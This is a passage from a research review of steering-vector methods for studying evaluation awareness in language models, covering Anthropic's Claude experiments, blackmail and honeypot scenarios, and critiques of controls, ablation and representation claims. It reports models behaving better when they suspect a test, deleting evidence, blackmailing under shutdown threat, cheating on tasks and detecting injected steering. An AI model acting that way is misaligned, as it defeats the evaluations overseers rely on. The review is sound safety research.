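| Sparse autoencoder features that became more active on misalignment tests during training | Suspicious or fake content; fictional entities and other fiction; text written by machines; AI safety and rationalism |
| Features found in other ways, such as inspecting replies that mention a test | Surreal or fantastical content; fiction and fantasy; hypothetical or fictional situations; illusions and imagination; tests or lessons sent by God or fate; life inside a dream or simulation |
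| Differences between the last-token activations of two prompts | Fictional vs. real scenario; hypothetical vs. current situation; testing vs. conversation; testing vs. no such statement |

Each difference came from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Most of the feature labels are about fiction, fakery or dreams, and few are about testing AI systems.

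The main experiment used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong to its own benefit. Anthropic subtracted one vector at a time at every token and recorded how often the model mentioned a test and how often it took misaligned (harmful or deceptive) actions. It ran similar experiments on two other sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned after subtracting a vector | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
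|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced mentions of a test, but the effect on behavior was much less consistent. With most vectors, the model took misaligned actions on either none of the prompts or between 1% and 5% of them.

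In one honeypot, company emails reveal that the model has been leaking its employer's techniques to students, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without a record. Without steering, the model refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted the testing-versus-conversation vector, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic considers this suggestive evidence that awareness of being tested can affect behavior even when the reply doesn't mention it. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, and unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually do discuss it. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning.

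To check whether any strong push would cause misbehavior, Anthropic subtracted ten random sparse autoencoder features. These features reduced mentions of a test by less, and none caused a misaligned action. This is useful evidence, but ten features is a small sample. Even if a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions on these prompts, ten random ones would all fail to do so about 6% of the time. The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features but not as the four prompt differences, whose lengths varied, so the comparison doesn't control for the size of the push from the vector in the file-deletion example.

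Subtracting a vector is also different from removing what it represents. A sparse autoencoder feature never has a negative coefficient in normal use, but subtracting a fixed amount at every token in effect makes that coefficient negative wherever the feature was weak or absent. This may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, with the same risks as in swapping experiments. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without garbled text, and calls for more systematic methods.

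### Long audits and natural variation

Anthropic repeated the experiment in longer audits, in which another AI model set up scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rated its conduct. Subtracting either the feature for fake or suspicious content or the fictional-versus-real difference increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The largest effects significantly exceeded those of random features at the same steering strength. For example, the model refused to train on user data marked "do not use" when it wasn't steered, but with the fake-content feature subtracted, it used the data and wrote that doing so broke the policy.

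The steered model complied more with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, but did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Settings with fewer mentions of a test tended to have more concerning behavior. Anthropic points out that this could mean that one internal representation affects both, or that writing "this is a test" itself makes the model behave better.

Anthropic also tested whether the features' activity predicts misaligned actions without steering. It sampled ten replies to each honeypot from an earlier training snapshot, because the final model too rarely replied without mentioning a test. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four features from the first row of the table predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly. The prediction was even weaker when Anthropic used only the features' activity on the prompt. So the features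 that can change the behavior explain little of its natural variation, even though one of them had become more active over training as misbehavior declined.

Another method amplified the changes between two models instead of choosing a vector. At each token, Anthropic computed

amplified logits = new model's logits + α(new model's logits − old model's logits)

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model and α = 1, the amplified Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier, sometimes in scenarios where the ordinary model had not mentioned one. This suggests that information about the test was already influencing the model's word probabilities, but it doesn't show which internal direction carries that information.

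Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on evaluation awareness. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive to the same vectors, and when steered it sometimes misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to awareness. It acknowledges that its vectors might mix awareness with ethical behavior. If a vector were the average of a "test" direction and an "ethics" direction, subtracting it would cause misbehavior even if awareness had no influence. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct. This is a reasonable argument about what the vectors were meant to represent, but a label describes when a feature is active and doesn't cover all of the feature's effects on the network.

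The more reassuring claim is that even the steered Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4. If awareness was improving Sonnet 4's behavior too, suppressing it would make Sonnet 4 behave worse and widen the gap in Sonnet 4.5's favor. This supports only the relative claim and doesn't establish how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in deployment.

### A model with a known deployment behavior

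We could judge steering better if we already knew what the model did in deployment. Hua and colleagues created such a case in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (ICLR 2026). They trained a model to use Python type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data a program handles) during evaluation but not during deployment.

The researchers trained the model in two steps to imitate how such behavior might arise naturally. They first trained it on documents that described it as using type hints only in evaluations and knowing that a particular cue always meant a test. They then trained it to write type hints in evaluation settings. After this training, the model wrote more type hints in evaluation contexts than in deployment.

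They took their steering vector from the original model, before this training, so it could not have been fitted to the type-hint behavior. Heidari and colleagues reused the vector's 16 pairs of prompts and describe them as contrasting phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Steering made the trained model act as if it were deployed, even when the cue for a test was present.

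This is the strongest support for the method, because the researchers could compare the steered behavior with the right answer. An evaluator would also have to build a vector this way, without knowing which behavior the model changes in tests. But a vector that suppressed type hints for an unrelated reason could pass the same test, so it matters whether comparison vectors have the same effect. Honesty and restraint can depend on many parts of a model, so they may also be harder to switch than a harmless coding habit that researchers deliberately linked to evaluation.

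A more capable model might notice that it is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect an added steering vector and identify its concept. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections, including those for concepts absent from its training. Released models may not have this ability, since these models were trained specifically for it. But a model that detected an added "this is not a test" vector would have excellent evidence that it was in a test.

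### Unrelated sentences that change blackmail rates

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Vectors from unrelated contrasts reportedly changed the blackmail rate as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness. One of the unrelated vectors came from two sentences about whether someone placed a book on the top or bottom shelf.

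A rise in blackmail after suppressing "this is a test" isn't evidence that awareness of the test was preventing blackmail if an arbitrary contrast, such as the book vector, has the same effect. The awareness vector might still work through awareness and the book vector through something else, since many different vectors can produce the same behavior. But we can't determine that from the blackmail rate alone.

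Steering with vectors that have little to do with testing can also change how often a model blackmails. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* studied Gemma 3 12B on a prompt where it faces shutdown and blackmails an executive about two thirds of the time. A "desperate versus calm" vector raised or lowered that rate, but standard steering methods did not work well on the direction that revealed the model's decision.

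Side effects are easy to see at such intermediate rates. If a side effect adds 2 to the log-odds of misbehavior, a rate of 50% rises to 88%, but a rate of 0.1% rises only to 0.7%, which would usually produce zero or one misaligned action in 100 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate on the honeypots was zero before steering, so steering with random features could have shifted the odds of misbehavior considerably without causing any misaligned action. A shift of 4.5 in the log-odds, however, would have raised a rate of 0.1% to about 8%. The comparison would be more sensitive if Anthropic also reported how each vector changed the probability of a misaligned action.

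*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the one from GLM-5. In experiments that focused on two small Gemma 3 models, steering along evaluation-awareness directions at several layers changed the results of three other tasks, while steering with random vectors did not.

The two results are compatible because random vectors and unrelated contrasts are different controls. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 1/64 with any given direction. Suppose that a model's activations vary mainly within 100 of those dimensions, and that the direction with the most influence on blackmail lies within them. The difference between the model's activations on two ordinary sentences will also lie mostly within them. Its cosine with the blackmail direction will typically be about 1/10, more than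 six times that of a random vector, even if the sentences have nothing to do with blackmail.

A random vector therefore tests whether any vector of a given length would have the effect. An unrelated contrast tests whether any shift between two natural texts would have it. This second test is stricter and closer to the objection that matters. Anthropic's random sparse autoencoder features fall between the two because they are directions learned from real activations, but each may represent something much more specific than the difference between two whole sentences. The comparison vectors that failed to reproduce the effect in Gemma and Claude do not rule out the problem in GLM-5.

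A more informative control splits the contrast into its parts. In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, researchers built a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted an automated grader with a human evaluator. Steering toward the automated grader worsened behavior in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but not in one about blackmail. A commenter on the automated-grading post repeated part of the work with separate vectors for who evaluates and for the criterion, and with a random vector. Some of the resulting trait scores were:

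| Vector added at strength 0.3 | Agreeableness | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 19 |
| Original contrast | 62 | 33 |
| Evaluator only | 68 | 42 |
| Criterion only | 70 | 13 |
| Random | 78 | 24 |

The original contrast seems to have a specific effect on power-seeking when compared with the random vector. Of the split vectors, the evaluator vector raised the score by 23 points and the criterion vector lowered it by 6, so the effect seems to have two opposing sources. The commenter calls the work rushed, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

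### Recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Safety assessments often use a drop in stated awareness as a sign that steering has reduced awareness itself. The August 2026 study by Heidari and colleagues tested how closely the two are related in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed the direction from the 16 prompt pairs and used it as a probe. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

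The models rarely mentioned a test in their replies. An AI judge rated each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation), and gave a 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Across prompts, the probe's score and the judge's score had a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model and layer. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was below what random directions reached.

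That doesn't quite show that internal and stated awareness are unrelated. When almost every reply has the same rating, even a perfect predictor can't achieve a high rank correlation. In Qwen3-32B, 5.3% of replies scored above 0, which limits the correlation to about 0.39 if we compare reply by reply. The observed correlation was 0.188, about half that limit, while random directions gave 0.134. The probe may contain some information about what Qwen mentions, but not much.

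Heidari and colleagues still changed what four of the models wrote by steering with the same direction, raising the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the rating, because ratings were already close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that steering can add statements about tests, but not that it can remove awareness of being tested, as safety assessments require.

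In the study's two Olmo 3 models, the measures also developed at different stages of training. The base models already distinguished the two kinds of prompt. After the first stage of instruction training, the direction hardly changed, with cosines of at least 0.998 between later stages, but the effect of steering with it kept growing. Further training evidently changed how the rest of the network responded to nearly the same direction.

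Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same intervention while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. They found that the directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their behavior. Similarly, a vector that stops a model from mentioning tests might not change whatever makes it behave differently when tested.

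A vector for evaluation awareness can also capture the format of a test. Nayan and colleagues measured how well 37 open models could tell evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. In a second dataset, tests could look like casual chat and real requests could look like benchmark questions. On that dataset, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, so both had mostly been detecting the format. Probes on the models' activations kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that the models themselves failed to classify reliably. Contrasts between sentences with the same format, like most of those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, make a vector less likely to capture format.

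Even a clean representation of "test versus real" might not control safety behavior in the expected way. Averaged over 35 models, compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% for the original prompts. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader and to 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real. If a test and the real world were opposite ends of one scale that controls compliance, these two statements should have had opposite effects.

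### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic continued to use steering after Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later system card in which the most effective intervention raised misbehavior above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Sonnet 4.5. Random vectors and the other awareness vectors had much smaller effects. In a blackmail scenario, Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to estimate how much awareness went unstated. This at least checks whether steering reduces the internal signal as well as the model's remarks about it.

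Natural language autoencoders are another way to look for unstated awareness. One network turns an activation into a written description, and a second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. If the descriptions of an unsteered model's activations often mention a test, this is evidence of awareness obtained without pushing the model into an unusual state. But a description can help with reconstruction and still contain false details. Like a probe, a description also can't show that the information affects what the model does.

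The debate over Anthropic's newest models concerns that last step. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness to a specific choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

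The critique is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. This omission matters because of how a high score is defined. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, the next question is what the model would have chosen otherwise. It might have blackmailed someone, or it might have done the same thing without remarking on the test. A judge who sees only the original transcript can't observe the alternative. Steering is an attempt to produce that alternative, though its side effects are uncertain.

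Changing the prompt is a simpler experiment than steering. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to the Mythos assessment. However, it comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also adds to whatever awareness of being tested the model already had, and removing that awareness may have a different effect.

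Changing the prompt can also reduce evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness even in capable models.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in evaluations and in similar production situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations, which challenges the assumption that evaluation awareness makes models look safer than they are. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective raised its success rate substantially,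 and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate substantially. The gaps between evaluation and production were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

A Google DeepMind team found something similar in Gemini, according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*. The model took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge, and one of its reasoning traces treated blackmail as the solution. Suppressing "this is a test" in such a model could make it behave better, and an evaluator who expected test awareness only to improve behavior might wrongly conclude that awareness didn't matter. A vector for what the model thinks the test is about would address the cause more directly, but it would need the same comparison vectors.

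## What a successful intervention does and does not show about representation

The same steering result can support conclusions of very different strength. If subtracting a vector raises a model's blackmail rate, a cautious conclusion is that this vector changed this behavior on these prompts. A much stronger one is that the model has an internal direction for "this is a test" and uses it whenever it selects an action. Several conclusions lie between these two, and a stronger conclusion can be false even when the weaker ones are true.

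| Conclusion, from weakest to strongest | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| This push changes this behavior here | Unsteered runs on the same prompts, with the spread of effects as well as the average | The change is within the noise or comes from the grader |
| The steered site lies upstream of the behavior | Copying the whole activation from another input also changes the behavior | The copy has no effect, so the push may have opened a dormant pathway |
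| The effect is specific to this vector | Comparison vectors, including ones from unrelated contrasts | An unrelated contrast has the same effect |
| The unmodified model uses this direction | Natural variation along the direction predicts the behavior, and ablation weakens it | The direction barely varies on ordinary text, or the behavior doesn't follow it |
| The model encodes the concept linearly | Intermediate inputs lie at intermediate points and have intermediate effects | Intermediate inputs lie off the line, or stronger pushes produce a different behavior |
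| One encoding serves all contexts | The same vector works about equally well on new tasks, formats and kinds of output | The effect disappears on a second task |

The order reflects how much evidence is still missing after a steering vector works. The order isn't a strict chain of implication, because a model can encode a concept linearly without ever using it.

### One push, several variables

If changing the activation at some layer changes the output, that layer can affect the output. This is nearly guaranteed in the residual stream, because the model computes everything later at that token from the activation there. Researchers usually mean the stronger claim that the difference between ordinary inputs reaches the output through the site they steered. That claim failed for a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small, where steering along a learned direction shifted the model's preference between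 two names, but copying in the layer's whole activation from another input did not.

Showing that an effect is specific to one concept is harder. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation helps explain why. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y. Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it also changes other variables that could affect Y. For example, giving people a tablet that contains both a painkiller and caffeine can't show that the painkiller makes them alert, because the caffeine could be responsible.

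Steering lets the researcher control every number in an activation, but it is a good intervention on a concept only if the vector changes nothing else that affects the behavior. A mean-difference vector rarely meets this condition, because it contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of texts used to compute it.

In their study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They built one steering vector from the instruction "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", which combines risk with a large number. They also built twelve "shortcut" directions for things like quantities, task wording and response format, and removed them from their steering vectors. After the removal, vectors built from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on the model's choices.

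The other 68% wasn't necessarily spurious. In a card game where each extra card adds risk, choosing a larger number is part of taking more risk, and Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcuts may express part of the intended behavior. Researchers must decide which variables count as separate before they can judge whether an intervention is fat-handed, and they can't use the steering experiment to make that decision.

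Interventionism doesn't require interventions to be natural, so an effect through a dormant pathway is still a causal effect, though it may hold only over a limited range. In the small network that Grant and colleagues used to illustrate dormant pathways, the effect changed with the context. When they moved the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations, the switch to class A disappeared. This is a useful check on whether an effect depends on leaving the natural range, although a mixture of natural activations may itself be unnatural.

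### Information, use and misrepresentation

Even a well-targeted push leaves open whether the model represents the concept. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- it carries information about the property,
- the system uses that information to perform its task, and
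- it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding motivates the last criterion with an imagined error by BERT, an older language model. BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. Harding regards the three criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

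In this framework, the pattern of activations across all the task's inputs is the representation. A steering vector is a displacement that a researcher adds to that pattern, so successful steering bears on the criteria only indirectly. It provides no evidence of information, which requires measurements on unsteered activations. A mean difference already supplies some of that evidence, since the two groups' averages differ along it by construction, but a vector found by gradient descent may lie along a direction in which ordinary inputs never vary. Successful steering is partial evidence of use, because it shows that later layers would respond to a change, but not that they rely on one in ordinary text.

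The third criterion suggests a better use of steering. If a direction represents "this is a test", adding it during a real conversation should make the model mistake the conversation for a test. The model should then mention tests, answer questions about its situation as if it were being tested, and behave as it does in tests. A vector that merely favors one output would produce only one of these effects. Researchers could also look for mistakes the model makes without steering, such as taking a test for a real conversation. If the activation lies on the "real" side in those cases, and moving it to the "test" side makes the model behave as it does in other tests, the direction explains the model's errors as well as its successes. Harding proposes an intervention of this kind, called "correct", to test for misrepresentation.

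Other philosophers find the third criterion unnecessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation needn't include the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the criterion redundant for its purposes. To test for use, it checks whether the model's behavior gets worse as the supposed belief becomes less accurate. Even if misrepresentation isn't part of the definition, experiments on errors remain a good way to distinguish a representation from a part of the model that merely changes behavior when altered.

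*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. It argues that this may suit a particular application, but that a general account should avoid it. On Harding's account, a steering direction can represent risk *for a card game* even if it has no role in any other risky decision. Claiming that the model represents risk in general therefore requires evidence from several tasks.

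Natural variation along a steering direction allows a more exact test of how much the model uses that direction. Suppose that steering by one unit raises the log-odds of refusal by 2, and that harmful requests lie 0.5 units further along the direction than harmless ones. If the response is linear, the direction accounts for a difference of 1 in log-odds between the two kinds of request. If the actual difference is 6, most of it comes from something else, even though steering by 3 units would produce the full difference. Published steering studies seldom make this comparison, although researchers already collect the data it needs.

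### How ablation can mislead

Adding a vector to a model's activations tests whether that change is sufficient for a behavior, and ablating a direction tests whether the direction is necessary. Ablation can make a direction look necessary when it isn't, or unnecessary when it is, so the two tests together are not conclusive, though researchers often treat them as if they were.

Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two components is active, and harmful requests activate both. Removing one component changes nothing, because the other still produces the refusal. Ablating each one separately would therefore suggest that the model needs neither, although it uses both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards, calls this overdetermination and describes it as a central problem for causal methods. It also cites the "hydra effect", in which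 other parts of a network compensate for the part a researcher removed.

The remedy is to remove candidates together as well as separately. In the risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues, three families of steering vectors changed the models' answers to questionnaires. The vectors for risk-taking personalities kept 72% of their effect on average when the researchers removed the other families' directions from them one family at a time, but 7% when they removed the other families together. They edited the steering vectors rather than the model's own activations, but the logic is the same. Someone who stopped after the separate removals would have concluded that these vectors worked mostly through something the other families didn't share.

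Conversely, if removing a direction weakens a behavior, that does not show that the model uses that direction. If the model uses a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the removed one, the removal still deletes 36% of a signal along the direction the model uses. The removed direction may also carry correlated information, such as the length or formality of a request, that affects the behavior for other reasons.

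Ablation can also damage a model's ability to answer at all. Kocielnik and colleagues removed the twelve shortcut directions from the models' activations while the models answered questionnaires. Steering then stopped working, with a median of −0.11 of its original effect, compared with 0.99 after removing twelve random directions. This difference suggests that steering depends on the shortcuts, but the ablation also shifted the unsteered answers, so the researchers allow that it may simply have disrupted the models' ability to respond.

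The random directions are a weak control here. Twelve random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain about 0.3% of an activation's squared length, while directions for numbers and answer formats probably contain much more when a model is about to answer with a number. A fairer control would remove directions along which activations vary as much on the same prompts, but which have no obvious connection to the questionnaire.

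### Graded encodings and new contexts

A model can use a direction without using it as a scale. Grant and colleagues describe a "behaviorally binary" subspace, in which later layers respond only to whether a value is positive or negative. Projections of 0.1 and 10 then have the same effect, even though a probe would detect the concept, a large enough push would change the behavior, and the model would use the direction in ordinary text.

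Even then, the encoding might be graded, because the threshold may come from later layers. A claim about linear encoding therefore requires measuring natural activations for intermediate inputs as well as steering at intermediate strengths.

The claim that a model uses one encoding in all contexts is stronger still, because the model could encode a concept linearly in each context but along different directions. Testing more prompts with the same format can't rule this out. The test needs contexts that differ in whatever the vector might have picked up by accident, including the task, the wording and the way the model gives its answer.

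### What to assume when a vector works

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude beyond what their tests show. The most modest position treats steering as a way to adapt models, like fine-tuning or prompting. Ostermann and colleagues hold this view, which requires only that additions have predictable effects. But they also assume that approximate linear structure is stable and widespread enough for reliable intervention. They add that steering methods "target specific causal variables", which is a much stronger claim because it requires that such variables exist and that steering acts on them specifically.

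Their own comparison of methods supports the modest version. They rate the evidence as mixed, thin or task-dependent on two questions: whether mean differences generalize to new settings, and whether steering vectors of *any* kind can be combined with others. Under a strict reading of the linear representation hypothesis, vectors should combine easily.

A stronger position is that causal influence is the best available evidence of representation, since probing alone can't show that a model uses the information a probe finds. Grant and colleagues note that even researchers who find features by correlation often use an intervention as the "final judge" of whether they are meaningful. Failed steering can likewise be taken as evidence against linear representation. In a comment on the forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a researcher from the 2024 steerability survey by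 Tan and colleagues wrote that many concepts had steered poorly, which made him more inclined to believe that they weren't linearly represented. He added that this was not a rigorous conclusion.

How strongly a successful intervention supports linearity depends on how often the vector would have worked even if the concept were nonlinear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all concepts are linear, and that mean differences work for 80% of linear concepts and 30% of nonlinear ones. A working mean difference then raises the probability of linearity from 50% to 73%, and a failed one lowers it to 22%. If gradient descent finds a working vector for 99% of linear concepts and 95% of nonlinear ones, success raises the probability only to 51%. So causal influence can be the best evidence available and still be weak, especially when the search would have found a working vector for almost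 any concept.

Hewitt goes further and advises researchers not to rely on linearity at all, but to expect a network to process any intervention in a complex way and to concentrate on strong evaluations. In his companion note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, he disputes a common reason for expecting steering to work, which is that the residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs. If a researcher adds a vector v at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and can change its own output nonlinearly, so the final activation is not the old sum plus v, or plus any simple function of v.

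According to the note, a network without a residual stream is "linear" in the same sense, because its final activation is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the others. Additive layers may, according to the note, make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to additive pushes, but whether they do is an empirical question. The architecture makes steering less surprising but doesn't explain why a particular vector should work.

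Hewitt's warning is justified for the stronger conclusions, and his vector for four tasks shows how badly a test at a single steering strength can mislead. But even a strong evaluation can't cover every prompt, so anyone who relies on it must assume that untested prompts resemble the tested ones in some relevant way. Linearity offers a specific reason to expect this, and researchers can check that reason by predicting the results of new tests before running them. Linearity is more useful as a hypothesis tested this way than as a default assumption.

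### Randomized baselines

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had left out a correction for the thousands of comparisons they made, to show what happens without it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of its activations correlated with sentiment at the usual significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the chance correlations. Effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than those in a randomized network are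 more troublesome.

The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on the trained model and a randomized copy, with the copy's result as the baseline. For probes, this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many others much smaller. Researchers can also randomize less by resetting a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random or using an early training checkpoint. Each choice tests a different explanation.

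A randomized model writes gibberish, so its text can't be used to test for a behavior like blackmail. But it still produces the answer-token scores that most steering surveys use, and adding a mean difference might raise them. Suppose the answer showing some behavior is usually "Yes", and the model uses the same token vectors at its input and output, as GPT-2 does. A mean difference recorded at the answer token then contains the vector for "Yes" minus the vector for "No". Adding it tends to raise the score for "Yes" even if every layer in between is random. The randomized baseline would show that this part of the vector's steerability doesn't depend on what the model learned about the behavior.

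For free-form behavior, randomizing the contrast is more practical. A researcher can shuffle the labels on the training texts, recompute the mean difference, rescale it to the original length and steer with it. Each shuffle gives a vector made from the same texts without the intended contrast, and a few hundred texts provide as many of these vectors as anyone could test. Steering with shuffled-label vectors is a stricter control than steering with random directions, for the same reason that the vector from two sentences about a bookshelf was a stricter control in GLM-5.

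The paper acknowledges that beating a baseline is "a low bar". Two vectors can both outperform every random alternative and still support incompatible accounts of the model. The paper recommends more targeted interventions when several mechanisms can each produce the behavior, and narrower classes of explanation when too many explanations fit the data. It also warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, such as treating a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

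### Risk-taking: separate routes to words and choices

Kocielnik and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose how many cards to turn over, gaining rewards but risking a loss. In the other, it chose how far to pump up a balloon that might burst. They also gave each model two questionnaires, a general personality test and one with direct questions about risky activities. They added the same vectors at the same strength in the tasks and the questionnaires, and measured the results from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

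The vectors came from four sources. Some used instructions to take or avoid risk in the task, and some used the difference between situations in which the model itself chose more or less risk. Others used descriptions of risk-taking people, or broad personality profiles that never mention risk. The table gives the median effects, in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors:

| Source of the vector | Effect on risky choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
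|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 on risk, 6.9 on personality |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The researchers counted an effect only if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations. This is the 1% threshold of a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which is appropriate because each model had only eight random vectors for comparison. By that standard, vectors from descriptions and profiles changed the choices in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task, but they changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40.

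Several vectors for "risk-taking" worked on questionnaires but had no reliable effect on the risks the model took. On the questionnaires, they beat random directions and kept about two thirds of their effect after the shortcuts were removed. These results support a claim about how the model describes itself, but a researcher who had used only questionnaires would naturally have concluded that the model represents a taste for risk.

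The vectors built from differences between the model's own decisions do much better at changing behavior. They worked in all 16 combinations and kept 74% of their effect without the shortcuts. Because of how they were built, the model's activations along them also vary with what it does when nobody steers it. But a vector made for one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other, which contradicts the claim that it represents risk-taking in general. It may represent risk in the card game, or just a plan to turn over more cards.

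Task instructions seemed to affect both choices and questionnaire answers through one shared disposition. Once the researchers removed the shortcuts, the steering vectors' effect on choices no longer exceeded the threshold at any strength. The vectors probably had broad effects because they mixed several components.

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that models compute self-reports and choices through largely separate representations. They find that the vectors that change choices are nearly perpendicular to those that change self-reports, and that the choice vectors keep 92–97% of their effect when the self-report directions are removed from them. The second result adds little to the first, because a vector with a cosine of 0.1 to what is removed keeps 99.5% of its length, and we would expect it to keep most of its effect too.

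Vectors that start in different directions can also act through the same processing later in the network. When the researchers removed one choice-changing family's directions from the other family's vectors, 92% of the effect on choices remained. When they removed the same directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, only 61% remained for task instructions and 40% for the model's own choices. The two families are separate where the researchers add them but seem to depend on some of the same later processing. The same could be true of choice and self-report vectors, even though the cosines between them are low.

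The most striking experiment combined a vector B that changes choices with a vector S that changes self-reports:

v = (1 − β)B ± βS

When B and S were combined with a plus sign, choices and self-reports moved together in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77%, so that the model took more risk while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse. This rules out a single internal variable as the only route to both outputs, but both may still normally depend on a shared variable. If B mainly affects choices and S mainly affects self-reports, the reversal follows from adding their effects, even if ordinary text usually changes both together. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to measure how the two vary together in unsteered models.

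### Concept injection: planting a thought

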